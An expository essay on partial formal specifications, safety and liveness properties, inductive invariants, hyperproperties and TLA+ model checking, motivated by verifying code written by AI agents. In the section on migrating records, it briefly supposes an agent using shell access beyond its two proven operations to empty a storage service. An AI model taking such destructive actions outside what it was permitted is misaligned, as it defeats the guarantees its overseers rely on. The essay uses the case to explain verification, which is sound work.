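# Partial and lightweight specifications for checking the work of AI agents

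## What a specification is and why complete ones are rare

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing what a computer system should do and checking that it does. Engineers have mostly used them for small, critical programs, because completely describing a large system takes more work than almost anyone will do, and proving that the code meets the description takes even more. Stating a few properties precisely and having a machine check only those takes less work. This practice matters more now that AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell or a code editor) write more code than people read.

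Suppose a company asks an agent to build a storage service that lets other programs save a value under a key and later use the key to get the value back. The agent works for four days and returns 40,000 lines of code with a summary that lists every feature as finished. Nobody at the company is going to read all of that code, so the company needs some other reason to rely on it.

Those 40,000 lines are the implementation. A specification states which behaviours of the system are acceptable, precisely enough that the code can be checked against it. A first specification for this service might be that once the service has confirmed that it stored value *v* under key *k*, every request for *k* returns *v* until somebody overwrites or deletes *k*. This specification leaves out disks, caches and network messages. Code is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification. Wing's *A Specifier's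 Introduction to Formal Methods* calls a method formal when it has a mathematical basis, typically a specification language, that precisely defines terms like "implementation" and "correctness".

A test runs the implementation on one input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, it might store 7 under "apple", request "apple", and expect 7. Whatever decides whether a result is correct is the oracle, and it need not be a list of answers that a person worked out. For the storage service, it could be a plain in-memory dictionary, perhaps thirty lines long. If the dictionary and the service receive the same ten thousand commands, any difference in their replies points to a fault in one of them. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, did something similar with their Aurora database. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai,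 describes how they ran large volumes of random queries through a version that spreads its data over several partitions, and compared the answers with those from the version that does not.

Model checking examines a small model of the design, not the code. The model of the storage service might have three servers, one client and two keys, with messages that can arrive in any order and servers that can crash at any moment. The checker automatically explores the states this model can reach, looking for one that breaks a property, such as a state in which the service has confirmed a write but no surviving server holds it. An ordinary test would find that state only if it happened to produce the exact ordering of a crash and two messages that leads to it. The team behind Amazon's S3 storage service modelled its protocol this way when it changed what a reader sees immediately after a write, and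 Brooker and Desai credit the exercise with removing several design bugs early. Even if a design passes the check, the 40,000 lines of code may not follow it.

A proof covers every possible input. For example, it could show that the routine that decodes records from disk never reads past the end of its buffer, whatever bytes the disk returns. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning what users want into checkable specifications, notes that tests check only finitely many inputs, but that proofs need richer specifications and more sophisticated automation. Both methods require someone to write a specification first.

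### The cost of completeness

A full functional specification fixes the correct result for every input and situation in scope. The sentence about *k* and *v* is far from complete. It leaves open what the service returns for a key that nobody has stored, whether deleting a missing key is an error, and what happens to a write if the disk fills up halfway through. It also leaves open whose value survives when two clients write the same key at the same instant, and whether all readers must agree on it. Each question has several defensible answers, and somebody has to choose one and keep it consistent with the others. Even specifications of tiny functions can have gaps. The newsletter Computer Things specifies a function that returns the largest element of a set, then acknowledges in a footnote that the specification is incomplete because it doesn't cover the empty set.

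An omission in a specification can let a wrong program pass verification. *claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing formal specifications with the English requirements behind them, gives the example of a sorting program proved to meet the specification that its output is in increasing order. The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, so a program that always returned an empty list would also pass. The proof is still valid, because the verifier checks the program only against the specification, not against the original requirement.

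If the author closes every such gap, the specification starts to approach the program in length. The programming blog Haskell for all makes this point against people who hope to write specifications and leave the rest to agents, arguing that their work has changed form but demands as much precision as before. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the one-line specification "The output is in order and contains the same items as the input" covers a sorting routine of any length. But the argument is fair for a service whose behaviour is mostly special cases.

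Unusually detailed figures for the effort of writing a complete specification and proving that code meets it come from seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system, which runs with full control of the hardware). Its developers proved that the C code implements a specification of what the kernel does. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that when the proof was first completed in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, written by hand and checked by machine. Design, documentation, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years.

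*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives a slightly lower total of 22.7 person-years, with 2.2 spent building the kernel and 20.5 on the correctness proof. Of the proof effort, 9 person-years went into general tools and libraries and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. That comes to $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need only 8 person-years, about twice what a standard estimating tool predicts for ordinary development with no assurance. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and Trustworthy Systems count another 144 that the verification found.

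Writing seL4's abstract specification took four person-months and writing a more detailed executable one took three, so the proofs took nearly twenty times as much effort as the specifications. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the rule that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Taken at face value, this means a specification five times as large as seL4's would need 25 times the effort, or 275 person-years instead of 11. Dividing a specification of size *n* into *k* equal and independent modules would reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*, so five modules would take 55 person-years. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original.

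Whenever seL4 changes, the team must re-establish every proof the change affects. Klein and colleagues report that small optimisations which took a day to write took two or three days to verify, and that one large optimisation took five person-months. A microkernel changes slowly compared with commercial software. A company that alters its storage service every week would have to re-establish the affected proofs every week.

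seL4's specification is complete only within its scope. The proof assumes that the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. It covers a single processor core and cannot rule out information leaks through timing. Even within that scope, the specification at first left open some choices that user programs could observe. The team had to remove these choices to prove that the kernel protects confidential information. Removing them and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months. No proof can establish that a specification has all the properties its users expect, because, as Heiser points out, those expectations are informal.

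### Dodds's argument

Judging by these figures, the main obstacle seems to be the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives this as the reason formal verification is still mostly confined to research projects. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, thinks that for most software the problem arises earlier, in writing the specification. Dodds (2025), in *Specifications Don't Exist*, distinguishes what is difficult from what is merely expensive. A formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but people have verified a compiler before and know how to do it. A formally verified web browser would be difficult, because nobody can state formally what a browser is.

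Dodds argues that useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically clean, easy to reason about, confined to a clear boundary between the system and the outside, acceptable to both designers and users, and stable when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels meet these conditions naturally, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded. Dodds infers that the successes come from a small and unrepresentative niche. Elsewhere he finds too many informal specifications that contradict one another. Clients have handed him anything from a two-slide presentation to 7,000 pages of requirements. When he reports that the system departs from the document, they answer that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When he sits down with them to write a formal specification, they have no view on most of the situations he raises,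 and don't need one for their own work.

His main case is the PDF document format, which Galois spent several years trying to formalize. It should have been an easy case, because PDF has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. But users blame the reader program when a document fails to open, so every reader repairs malformed documents, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection of PDFs, most were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The resulting specification matched neither what real readers do nor what anyone thinks they should do.

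The evidence for this is one practitioner's experience and one case studied in depth, and PDF is a hard case because many independent vendors would have to agree. The company with the storage service can decide on its own that deleting a missing key is an error. It would still have to make several hundred such decisions, and Dodds doubts that starting from a rigorous formal specification would be worth the effort in most cases. The article's title also overstates its argument. Dodds gives the guarantee that a safe program in the Rust language makes no memory errors as an example of a simple specification, and a browser could meet it without anyone defining what a browser is. He also counts a test case as a limited, partial specification and praises it for being immediately useful. He does deny that most systems have a complete and coherent specification waiting to be written out.

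*Intent Formalization* offers an answer to Dodds's point, though it does not address him directly. It treats specifications as a spectrum. A few targeted ones, placed where a request is likely to be ambiguous, already provide guardrails that are worth the effort, and a team can work towards a full functional specification where it needs the reliability. This position is compatible with Dodds's, and the dispute with Kleppmann is partly about which software is being discussed. Kernels support Kleppmann's view, since specifying one takes months and proving it takes years. But *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) suggests that proofs may take little effort when agents write them. If so, Dodds expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck. "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," he writes, referring to Anthropic's AI model.

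### Four kinds of partiality

In 1996, Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing proposed in *Lightweight formal methods* that ordinary software projects deliberately give up completeness. They thought full verification was prohibitively expensive outside safety-critical work, and that the realistic aim was to catch serious specification and design errors while they are still cheap to fix. Experience had shown that proof usually costs about ten times as much as specification, and that specification alone often exceeds a project's budget. They therefore wanted much cheaper specifications and automatic analysis, and they accepted partiality in four places to get them.

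Jackson and Wing begin with "partiality in language". Designers of specification languages had prized expressiveness, but no tool can analyse a language well if it can express any mathematical statement. Jackson and Wing would rather give up some expressiveness so that a machine can analyse what people write.

"Partiality in modelling" means choosing which details to include. Nobody can formalize everything about a large system, so the author must decide which details are worth the effort, and should know before starting which risks the specification addresses and where it will be inadequate. A model of the storage service might include crashes and lost messages but leave out permissions, billing and speed. A passing check on that model is then no evidence about who can read whose data.

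Jackson and Wing use "partial analysis" to mean choosing which way a tool should fall short, since no automatic analysis of a sufficiently expressive language can be both sound and complete. Because most specifications contain errors, they would sacrifice the ability to find proofs before the ability to find errors reliably. They expected the objection that this reduces analysis to testing, because a tool's failure to find faults no longer implies that there are none. They reply that testing's more serious defect is how often it misses faults that are there. A test suite samples a tiny proportion of cases, whereas a model checker can exhaustively check an enormous number of states. This is a good reply for design faults, but a weaker one for faults that the model leaves out or that exist only in the code.

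Jackson and Wing left the fourth, "partiality in composition", largely unsolved, and admitted that how to combine partial specifications was not well understood. A large system needs several of them, and they have to fit together. One specification for the storage service might require that every confirmed write survive the loss of any disk, and another that deleted data be unrecoverable within a day. Each is reasonable, but a service that keeps its backups for a month can satisfy the first and violate the second.

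AWS now takes much the same approach. It reserves proof for critical boundaries such as authorization, and elsewhere relies on checks that take less effort, such as property-based tests, which state a general property and try it on many generated inputs. The team behind ShardStore, a part of S3, used these tests throughout development. Brooker and Desai add, as Jackson and Wing did not, that the effort of writing a specification can be spread over several uses. The same specification can be used for model checking before anyone writes code, as the oracle in tests, and as a standard for checking production logs.

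The company with 40,000 unread lines might start with a single property, that the service never loses a confirmed write. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, and a service could satisfy it while giving every customer's data to anyone who requests it. Even for lost writes, how much a pass establishes depends on the method. Ten million random commands without a loss don't rule out a loss in some untested sequence. An exhaustive search of a three-server model doesn't show that the code follows the model, and a proof about the code still rests on assumptions about the disk. The company therefore has to ask which faults any lightweight, partial check excludes, and how firmly.

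## What a partial property rules out and what it permits

The requirement that the storage service never lose a confirmed write rejects some programs and accepts many others, including some that nobody would want. Treating a specification as the set of acceptable traces makes it possible to work out which programs it accepts. A trace is the sequence of states or events in one run of a system. In one trace of the storage service, a client stores 7 under "apple", the service confirms the write, a disk fails, and the client requests "apple" again. A program also has a set of traces, one for each way it could run given different inputs, message orders and failures. It satisfies the specification when all its traces are in the specification's set.

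A program is incorrect if even one of its traces falls outside the acceptable set. Adding a property to the specification can only remove traces from that set, and if there are no properties, every program passes. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which assesses specifications written by language models, notes that a verifier will accept a function whose only stated guarantee is "true". This is a vacuous pass, a successful check that shows nothing because the property was trivial or its condition never arose.

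### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separated two types of property because they need different kinds of proof. A safety property rules something out, such as losing a confirmed write. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, such as a reply to every request.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction precise. It treats every trace as an infinite sequence of states, with the final state repeated forever if the program stops. Let *P* be a set of such traces, and let αβ be the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β.

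- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside *P* for every β.
- *P* is a liveness property if for every finite α there is some β such that αβ is in *P*.

When a run violates a safety property, there is a moment after which nothing can repair the violation. With a liveness property, a run never reaches such a moment, because the required event could still happen.

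Every log of a recorded run is finite, so there are claims it can't refute. A log can show that a service returned a wrong value, but a log in which one request has waited three days doesn't refute the claim that every request eventually gets a reply. Engineers can avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "Every request gets a reply within two seconds" is a safety property, because a log can show the violation as soon as two seconds have passed without a reply. Similarly, nobody can refute "the agent will eventually finish" while the agent is still working, but "the agent will finish by Friday" can be refuted on Friday.

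Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "every request eventually gets a reply with the latest value" combines "no reply has an outdated value" with "every request eventually gets a reply". Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Given any property *P*, let *C* be the set of traces whose every finite beginning can be extended to a trace in *P*. *C* is a safety property because any trace outside it has a finite beginning that can't be extended to a trace in *P*, so every trace with that beginning is also outside *C*. *C* contains all of *P* and may also contain traces outside *P*, such as one where a request waits forever even though a reply could still have come at any point.

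Now let *L* be *P* together with every trace outside *C*. The only traces in both *C* and *L* are those in *P*. To show that *L* is a liveness property, take any finite beginning α. If some continuation of α is in *P*, it is also in *L*. If none is, every continuation of α lies outside *C* and is therefore in *L*.

A team that checks only safety properties therefore leaves the liveness part of its requirements unchecked. Alpern and Schneider observe that a safety property "can never require that something happens sometime". A storage service that ignores every request never loses a confirmed write, because it never confirms one. It also never returns a wrong value, shows one customer's data to another or fills the disk. Lamport's example of a safety property, that a program never stops with the wrong output, holds for a program that loops forever. Some safety properties are harder to satisfy,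 and an idle service would miss the two-second deadline. A useful test for any list of safety properties is whether a program that does nothing would pass. If it would, the list needs a deadline or a liveness property. Engineers do overlook liveness in practice, and those at AWS missed at least one liveness bug.

### How two properties can fix a function

When a program takes one input and returns one output, we can count the functions a property permits. *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language with a language model in its compiler, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. A function that takes three numbers, each 1, 2 or 3, and returns three such numbers has 27 possible inputs and 27 possible outputs.

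| Required of the output | Outputs allowed for (3, 1, 2) | Functions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 27²⁷, about 4.4 × 10³⁸ |
| It is in non-decreasing order | 10 | 10²⁷ |
| It rearranges the input | 6 | 6⁶ × 3¹⁸, about 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| It is in order and has the same sum as the input | 2 | 2¹⁹ = 524,288 |
| It is in order and rearranges the input | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the 27 triples are in non-decreasing order, so the order property allows ten outputs for each of the 27 inputs. This means 10²⁷ functions pass, including one that always returns (1, 1, 1). The rearrangement property allows six outputs for each of the six inputs with three different numbers, three for each of the 18 with exactly two equal numbers, and one for each of the other three. About 18 trillion functions pass, including the one that returns its input unchanged. Only sorting has both properties, because any three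 numbers have exactly one arrangement in non-decreasing order.

Each property removes exactly the wrong answers that the other lets through, and neither describes how to sort. A poorly chosen pair lets through many more wrong answers. For example, a tester might well require that the output be in order and have the same sum as the input. More than half a million functions satisfy both properties, and some of them turn (3, 1, 2) into (2, 2, 2).

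The result also depends on what the program sorts. *Djinnlang* requires a proof that "less than or equal to" is a total order on the elements to establish that sorting has only one answer. If the company sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith can come out in either order, and the specification leaves that choice to whoever writes the code.

Planting faults in real code and counting how many a property detects gives a rough measure of what the property rules out, since nobody can count the functions it permits. Zhang and Zhai (2026) did this in *POSTCONDBENCH* for 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects, using about 24 faulty versions of each. They asked language models to write postconditions, which are conditions that must hold when a method returns, and called a set of postconditions complete if the original method satisfied it in tests and every faulty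 version violated it. GPT-5 did best, writing complete sets for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the five models, fewer than half of the sets that the original code satisfied were complete. These are 2025 models, so the percentages are probably out of date. As Zhang and Zhai acknowledge, the measure is only a proxy, because a set that detects every planted fault may still miss others.

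A property can be almost right and still permit wrong answers. In one *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) example, a specification should have required that two numbers share no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a random sample of the machine-translated specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding* and found a handful with trivial solutions. Some of these gaps came from the translation, and others from incomplete specifications that people had written.

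### Inductive invariants and long runs

The storage service should run for years, so its traces have no maximum length and no amount of testing covers them all. Engineers can still prove a safety property for every trace if they find an inductive invariant. An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. To prove one by induction, engineers look for a condition that meets three requirements:

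1. It holds in every initial state.
2. Every step that starts from a state where it holds ends in a state where it holds.
3. It implies the safety property.

If the condition holds at the start and no step breaks it, it holds after any number of steps. The proof considers each kind of step once, so a run of ten million steps takes no more work to check than a run of ten. Lamport used this argument in 1977 to show that when a producer and a consumer share a buffer, the producer never adds a message when the buffer is full and the consumer never takes one when it is empty.

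But the safety property is often not inductive. Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur (2026), in *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols*, illustrate this with a ring of computers that must elect a leader. Each computer has a different number and sends it to its neighbour. A computer passes on any number larger than its own, discards any smaller one, and becomes leader if it gets its own number back. The safety property is that there is never more than one leader.

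Suppose computer 3, which has the largest number, is already leader, and the number 1 is on its way to computer 1. There is only one leader, so the safety property holds. But in the next step computer 1 receives its own number and becomes a second leader. No run reaches this state, because computer 3 would have discarded the 1. The proof must still cover it, because an inductive invariant must remain true after a step from any state that satisfies it. Lamport (2024) points out in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that this includes states no run can reach. So the engineer has to strengthen the condition until it excludes this state.

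Whenever a number is on its way back to its own computer, that computer has the largest number. Adding this fact still doesn't make the property inductive, because the same problem arises one step earlier in the ring. The property needs a claim about the whole journey, that every number in transit has passed only computers with smaller numbers. A computer forwards a number only if it is larger than the computer's own, so forwarding keeps the claim true. A number that returns to its own computer has passed all the others, so it must be the largest, and only one computer has the largest number. Ang and colleagues argue that designers don't naturally think this way, because they follow example runs and have little reason to consider states that can't occur.

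Finding a suitable invariant often takes experts weeks to months, according to Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for complete invariants for 29 distributed protocols and gave it the checker's feedback after each failed attempt. The model succeeded on 23. On one protocol for committing a transaction across several machines, it ran out of time after 44 attempts. Each attempt contained many correct clauses, but a single wrong clause invalidates the whole invariant, and the feedback didn't identify which clause was wrong. Cao and colleagues then used a search procedure that found specific bad states, asked the model for clauses to exclude them, and checked each clause separately. This way, the model solved all 29 protocols, and further proofs, written mostly by agents, confirmed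 that the invariants hold for any number of machines.

Finding invariants may therefore quickly become easier, but only for systems that somebody has already described precisely. Lamport describes an algorithm by its possible states, its initial states and the steps it can take from each state, with a separate condition for liveness. An agent's task rarely comes with such a description, though sometimes the company can supply one. Suppose it asks an agent to move two million customer records from an old database to a new storage service over several days. The safety property is that every record is always in at least one of the two. The agent has only two operations. "Copy" writes a record to the new service and, once the service confirms the write, marks the record as copied. "Delete" removes a record from the old database, but only if the record has that mark.

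The invariant is that every record is in at least one place and every marked record is in the new service. Copying keeps both parts true. Deleting removes only marked records, which are already in the new service. If the two operations work as described and nothing else changes the data, the agent can use them in any order for any number of days without losing a record. The proof does not depend on the agent's competence or intentions.

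The proof assumes that "copy" and "delete" are the only steps the agent can take. If the agent also has an ordinary shell, it could empty the new service to fix a formatting problem, and the proof doesn't cover that. The company also needs a condition it can check by inspecting the system's state. A database query can check whether a record is in the new service, but not whether the agent's code will be easy to maintain.

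Some rules concern the order of events, so the state has to include a record of the past. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. This rule becomes an invariant if one variable records whether the system has read a file and another records whether a network write followed. Lamport notes that adding variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. A run-time monitor, which checks an agent's actions as they occur, needs the same kind of record.

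### Secrecy as a property of the whole system

The rule about files and the network is a crude way to protect secrets because it also stops an agent that has read a harmless configuration file from sending a harmless request. A more precise rule would require that nothing the system sends out depends on the secret, but no set of acceptable traces can express this.

To see why, consider a program with one secret bit and one public output bit. A program that always outputs 0 leaks nothing, and neither does one that always outputs 1. Between them, the two programs produce all four combinations of secret and output. Any trace property that accepts both programs must therefore accept all four combinations, so it also accepts the program that outputs the secret. Somebody who observes a run in which both bits are 1 can't tell whether the program leaks without comparing it with a run in which the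 secret is 0.

Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a requirement on a system's whole set of traces. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the system's set of traces is one of them. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with high clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. Another example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under one second. This is a hyperproperty because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

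The storage service could leak information through its error messages. Suppose it replies "access denied" when another customer has stored something under the requested key, and "not found" when nobody has. Both replies are accurate and neither contains stored data. But a competitor who requests the key "merger-plan" learns whether another customer has used that key.

For many secrecy requirements, two runs are enough to demonstrate a violation. A checker can run two copies of the system with the same public inputs and different secrets, and look for a difference in their public outputs. "The public outputs never differ" is an ordinary safety property of the pair, so engineers can prove it with an inductive invariant. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this approach, with *k* copies, works for any requirement whose violations can always be demonstrated with *k* finite traces. Some definitions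 of secrecy are harder to check because they require that, for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. No finite set of partial runs can refute this, since the required run might exist outside the set.

Ordinary tools don't make these comparisons automatically. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) extended Alloy, a tool for analysing software designs, because Alloy checks each trace separately. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) found that relatively few formalizations consider hyperproperties, despite their importance for security.

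Secrecy can also be lost between a design and its code. If a design satisfies a trace property, so does any program whose traces all belong to the design, because removing traces can't introduce a bad one. Clarkson and Schneider show that this reasoning fails for some forms of secrecy. Their example is a design that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an observer can't infer the secret from them. But a program that always outputs the secret bit also satisfies the design, and it leaks the secret every time. The stricter two-copy check would reject the design, because one copy could output 0 while the other outputs 1. If a design passes that check, removing traces can't make it fail, because every pair of traces left in the program was already in the design.

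## Checking a design with TLA+ and connecting it to the code

A storage service whose code correctly implements its design can still lose a confirmed write if the design is faulty. Engineers can look for such faults before anyone writes code, for example by describing the design in TLA+. Leslie Lamport created this language to describe designs precisely enough for a machine to search them for errors.

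### A model and its checker

TLA+ expresses Lamport's states, initial states and steps as formulas. A state gives a value to each of the model's variables. Each kind of step is an action, which has a condition for when it can happen and an effect on the variables. Engineers write the properties they want to check, such as invariants, in the same language.

In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024), Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues use the example of several databases that must either all commit a transaction or all abort it. The model has four variables: the state of each database, the state of a manager that coordinates them, the set of databases that the manager knows are ready, and the messages sent so far. At the start, every database is working and there are no messages. One action lets a working database become "prepared" and send a message saying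 so. Another lets the manager announce a commit once it has received this message from every database. The invariant is that no database has aborted while another has committed.

TLC, a model checker for TLA+, starts from the initial states and tries every action that can happen in each. It checks the invariants in every new state it reaches and continues until it finds no new ones. If a state violates an invariant, TLC prints a trace of the steps that led to it. TLC normally explores states closer to the start first, so this trace is as short as possible.

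Suppose the storage service keeps a counter of the values a customer has stored. Two workers, A and B, each store a value at about the same time. Each reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. The counter starts at 0 and should end at 2, but the workers' steps can interleave in six ways.

| Order of steps | Final count |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
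| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

Four of the six orders lose an update, because both workers read 0 and both write 1. Two AI agents that edit the same configuration file can lose a change in the same way.

A model of this design needs one variable for the counter and two for each worker, which record its current step and the value it read. The model has 13 reachable states. TLC would find one where both workers have finished and the counter is 1, and would print a four-step trace leading to it. A common fix is to let a worker write only if the counter still has the value that worker read, and otherwise make the worker read again. With that condition in the model, the workers can no longer both finish with the counter at 1.

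People can check six orders by hand, but the number grows quickly. Two workers with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such workers in about 5.6 trillion. Many orders lead to the same state, so TLC doesn't have to follow each one separately. If a state recorded only how far each worker had got, two workers with ten steps each would have 11 × 11 = 121 states. This makes an exhaustive search possible, but every extra worker still multiplies the total by 11. Ten workers would have 11¹⁰ states, about 26 billion, even before the model includes any data or messages, so engineers keep their models small.

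### What AWS found

AWS engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that they had applied it to ten large systems and gives details for six components.

| System | Part that engineers modelled | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (storage) | Network algorithm that tolerates faults | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
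| S3 | Redistribution of data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs, some needing traces of 35 steps |
| EBS (disk volumes) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Data structure that works without locks | 223 | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and verified an aggressive optimisation |

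The models total about 3,000 lines and exposed ten bugs in the original designs. Engineers wrote some of the models in PlusCal, which looks more like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.

The DynamoDB designer had already tested the code with simulated network failures and stressed it for long periods on real hardware. He had also found several bugs in early versions of the design by writing informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. Running TLC on ten machines, he found that the service could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest trace that showed the fault had 35 steps. Even with only two possible next steps at each point, a design would have 34 billion sequences of that length, so random tests would be unlikely to hit the right one.

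Even rare coincidences like this one matter at the scale of AWS. S3 was already handling 1.1 million requests per second, and at that rate a fault that affects one request in a trillion would occur about every ten days. According to Newcombe and colleagues, AWS had observed many combinations of events at least as complicated as the one in the DynamoDB trace.

The designer was convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found this bug, but nobody can check that. Another case allows a better comparison with reviewing and testing. A bug in an S3 algorithm got through several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When he added the fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, TLC found a different sequence of steps that led to the same failure. A second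 fix passed. The engineer knew that the original bug existed, so the case doesn't show how often a team would find an unknown one, but nobody had known that the first fix was flawed.

The report comes from people who were promoting TLA+ within the company, and the systems in it are not a random sample. There are similar accounts from elsewhere, though people are more likely to pass on successes than failures. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* repeats one about the search software Elasticsearch. An engineer modelled it and found a bug that no user had reported, and the developers fixed it in the next version. A user of the old version later reported a strange fault that exactly matched the one from the model. The bugs that TLC finds can therefore be real faults in the software rather than artefacts of the model.

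The engineers missed the lock manager's liveness bug because they checked only safety properties on that model. TLC can also check liveness properties, but someone has to write them.

Newcombe and colleagues found that engineers at every level could learn TLA+ from scratch and get useful results in two to three weeks. But Brooker and Desai report that, as its use spread, many engineers outside the first teams struggled with a language that looks more like mathematics than programming. The early learners had mostly chosen TLA+ themselves, often because they had a hard problem to solve. In a slide on how quickly people learned it, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023, *TLA+ at AWS*) raise the possibility of survivorship bias.

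Instead of TLA+, many AWS teams now use P, a language in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. Programmers who build services out of communicating components already think of their systems this way. P's checker explores different orders of messages and failures, much as TLC does. The S3 team used P when it moved the service to strong consistency, which guarantees that a read after a confirmed write returns that write or a newer one.

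Models also help engineers make systems faster. By modelling Aurora's commit protocol in P and TLA+, a team found a way to commit a transaction across several machines in 1.5 network round trips instead of two, without giving up any safety property. Engineers tend to leave a working protocol alone if they can't tell whether a change is safe, and a model lets them find out before they touch the code.

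### What a passing model leaves out

A TLC run checks only a finite version of the design. If the model has three servers, TLC will miss a fault that needs four. An inductive invariant can cover any number of servers, but it takes more work to find.

Microsoft's engineers modelled the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform for cloud applications that keeps copies of a transaction log on several machines. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that the model had infinitely many states, since another transaction or election was always possible, so they limited the number of elections and client requests and the sequence of changes to the group of machines. An exhaustive search still took too long to repeat for every code change unless the limits were very tight. For routine use, they had TLC follow random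 runs through the model for a fixed time, and made failures less likely than other steps so that the runs got further. This found bugs quickly, but a random search can miss a bad state even in a small model.

A model also has to describe the system's surroundings. Engineers must state what they rely on, for example that a process keeps its local data unless it restarts, and then include crashes, disk errors and operators' actions. If the model assumes that a disk never loses data it has confirmed writing, TLC won't check what happens when one does. Lamport describes a similar failure on an Intel processor project. The verification team found hundreds of bugs in the design before the detailed hardware description existed. Only one microarchitecture bug in the areas they had covered reached the finished chip. They missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic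 would never interact with certain protocols.

A modeler must also decide how much happens in one step. If the counter model combined reading and writing into a single action, there would be only two orders, both ending at 2, and TLC would report no problem even though the real code would still lose updates.

This choice mattered in a model of the outage that hit AWS's Northern Virginia region in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the start of the outage to a fault much like the lost update. One program, the planner, regularly produced new plans for which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three independent programs, the enactors, applied them. Before starting to apply a plan, an enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. One enactor made this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second enactor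 applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow enactor, whose check was now out of date, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second enactor deleted that old plan while it was in use, which left DynamoDB's regional address pointing to no machines.

Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, rebuilt this fault in a small model with one planner and two enactors. In the first version, which ChatGPT had translated from a model in another language, an enactor did all its work in a single action, so the fault could not appear. Once Demirbas split that action into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the model had a trace in which an enactor deletes the active plan. But Demirbas already knew what had gone wrong, whereas a team working in advance would have had to think of modelling this component and then split the component's work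 at the right points. The DynamoDB engineers had modelled replication, but the fault was in the automation that manages network addresses.

Some failures involve no logic error. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 800. Clients that get no reply within a second try again, up to a total of three attempts. If the server pauses for several seconds, every waiting request times out, the clients retry, and the load rises towards 2,400 requests per second. The server can't keep up, so most replies arrive after the client has given up, clients keep retrying, and the overload continues after the pause ends. If every request needs three attempts, the load stays above 1,000 until clients make fewer than about 333 new requests per second, far below the 800 that the server used to handle.

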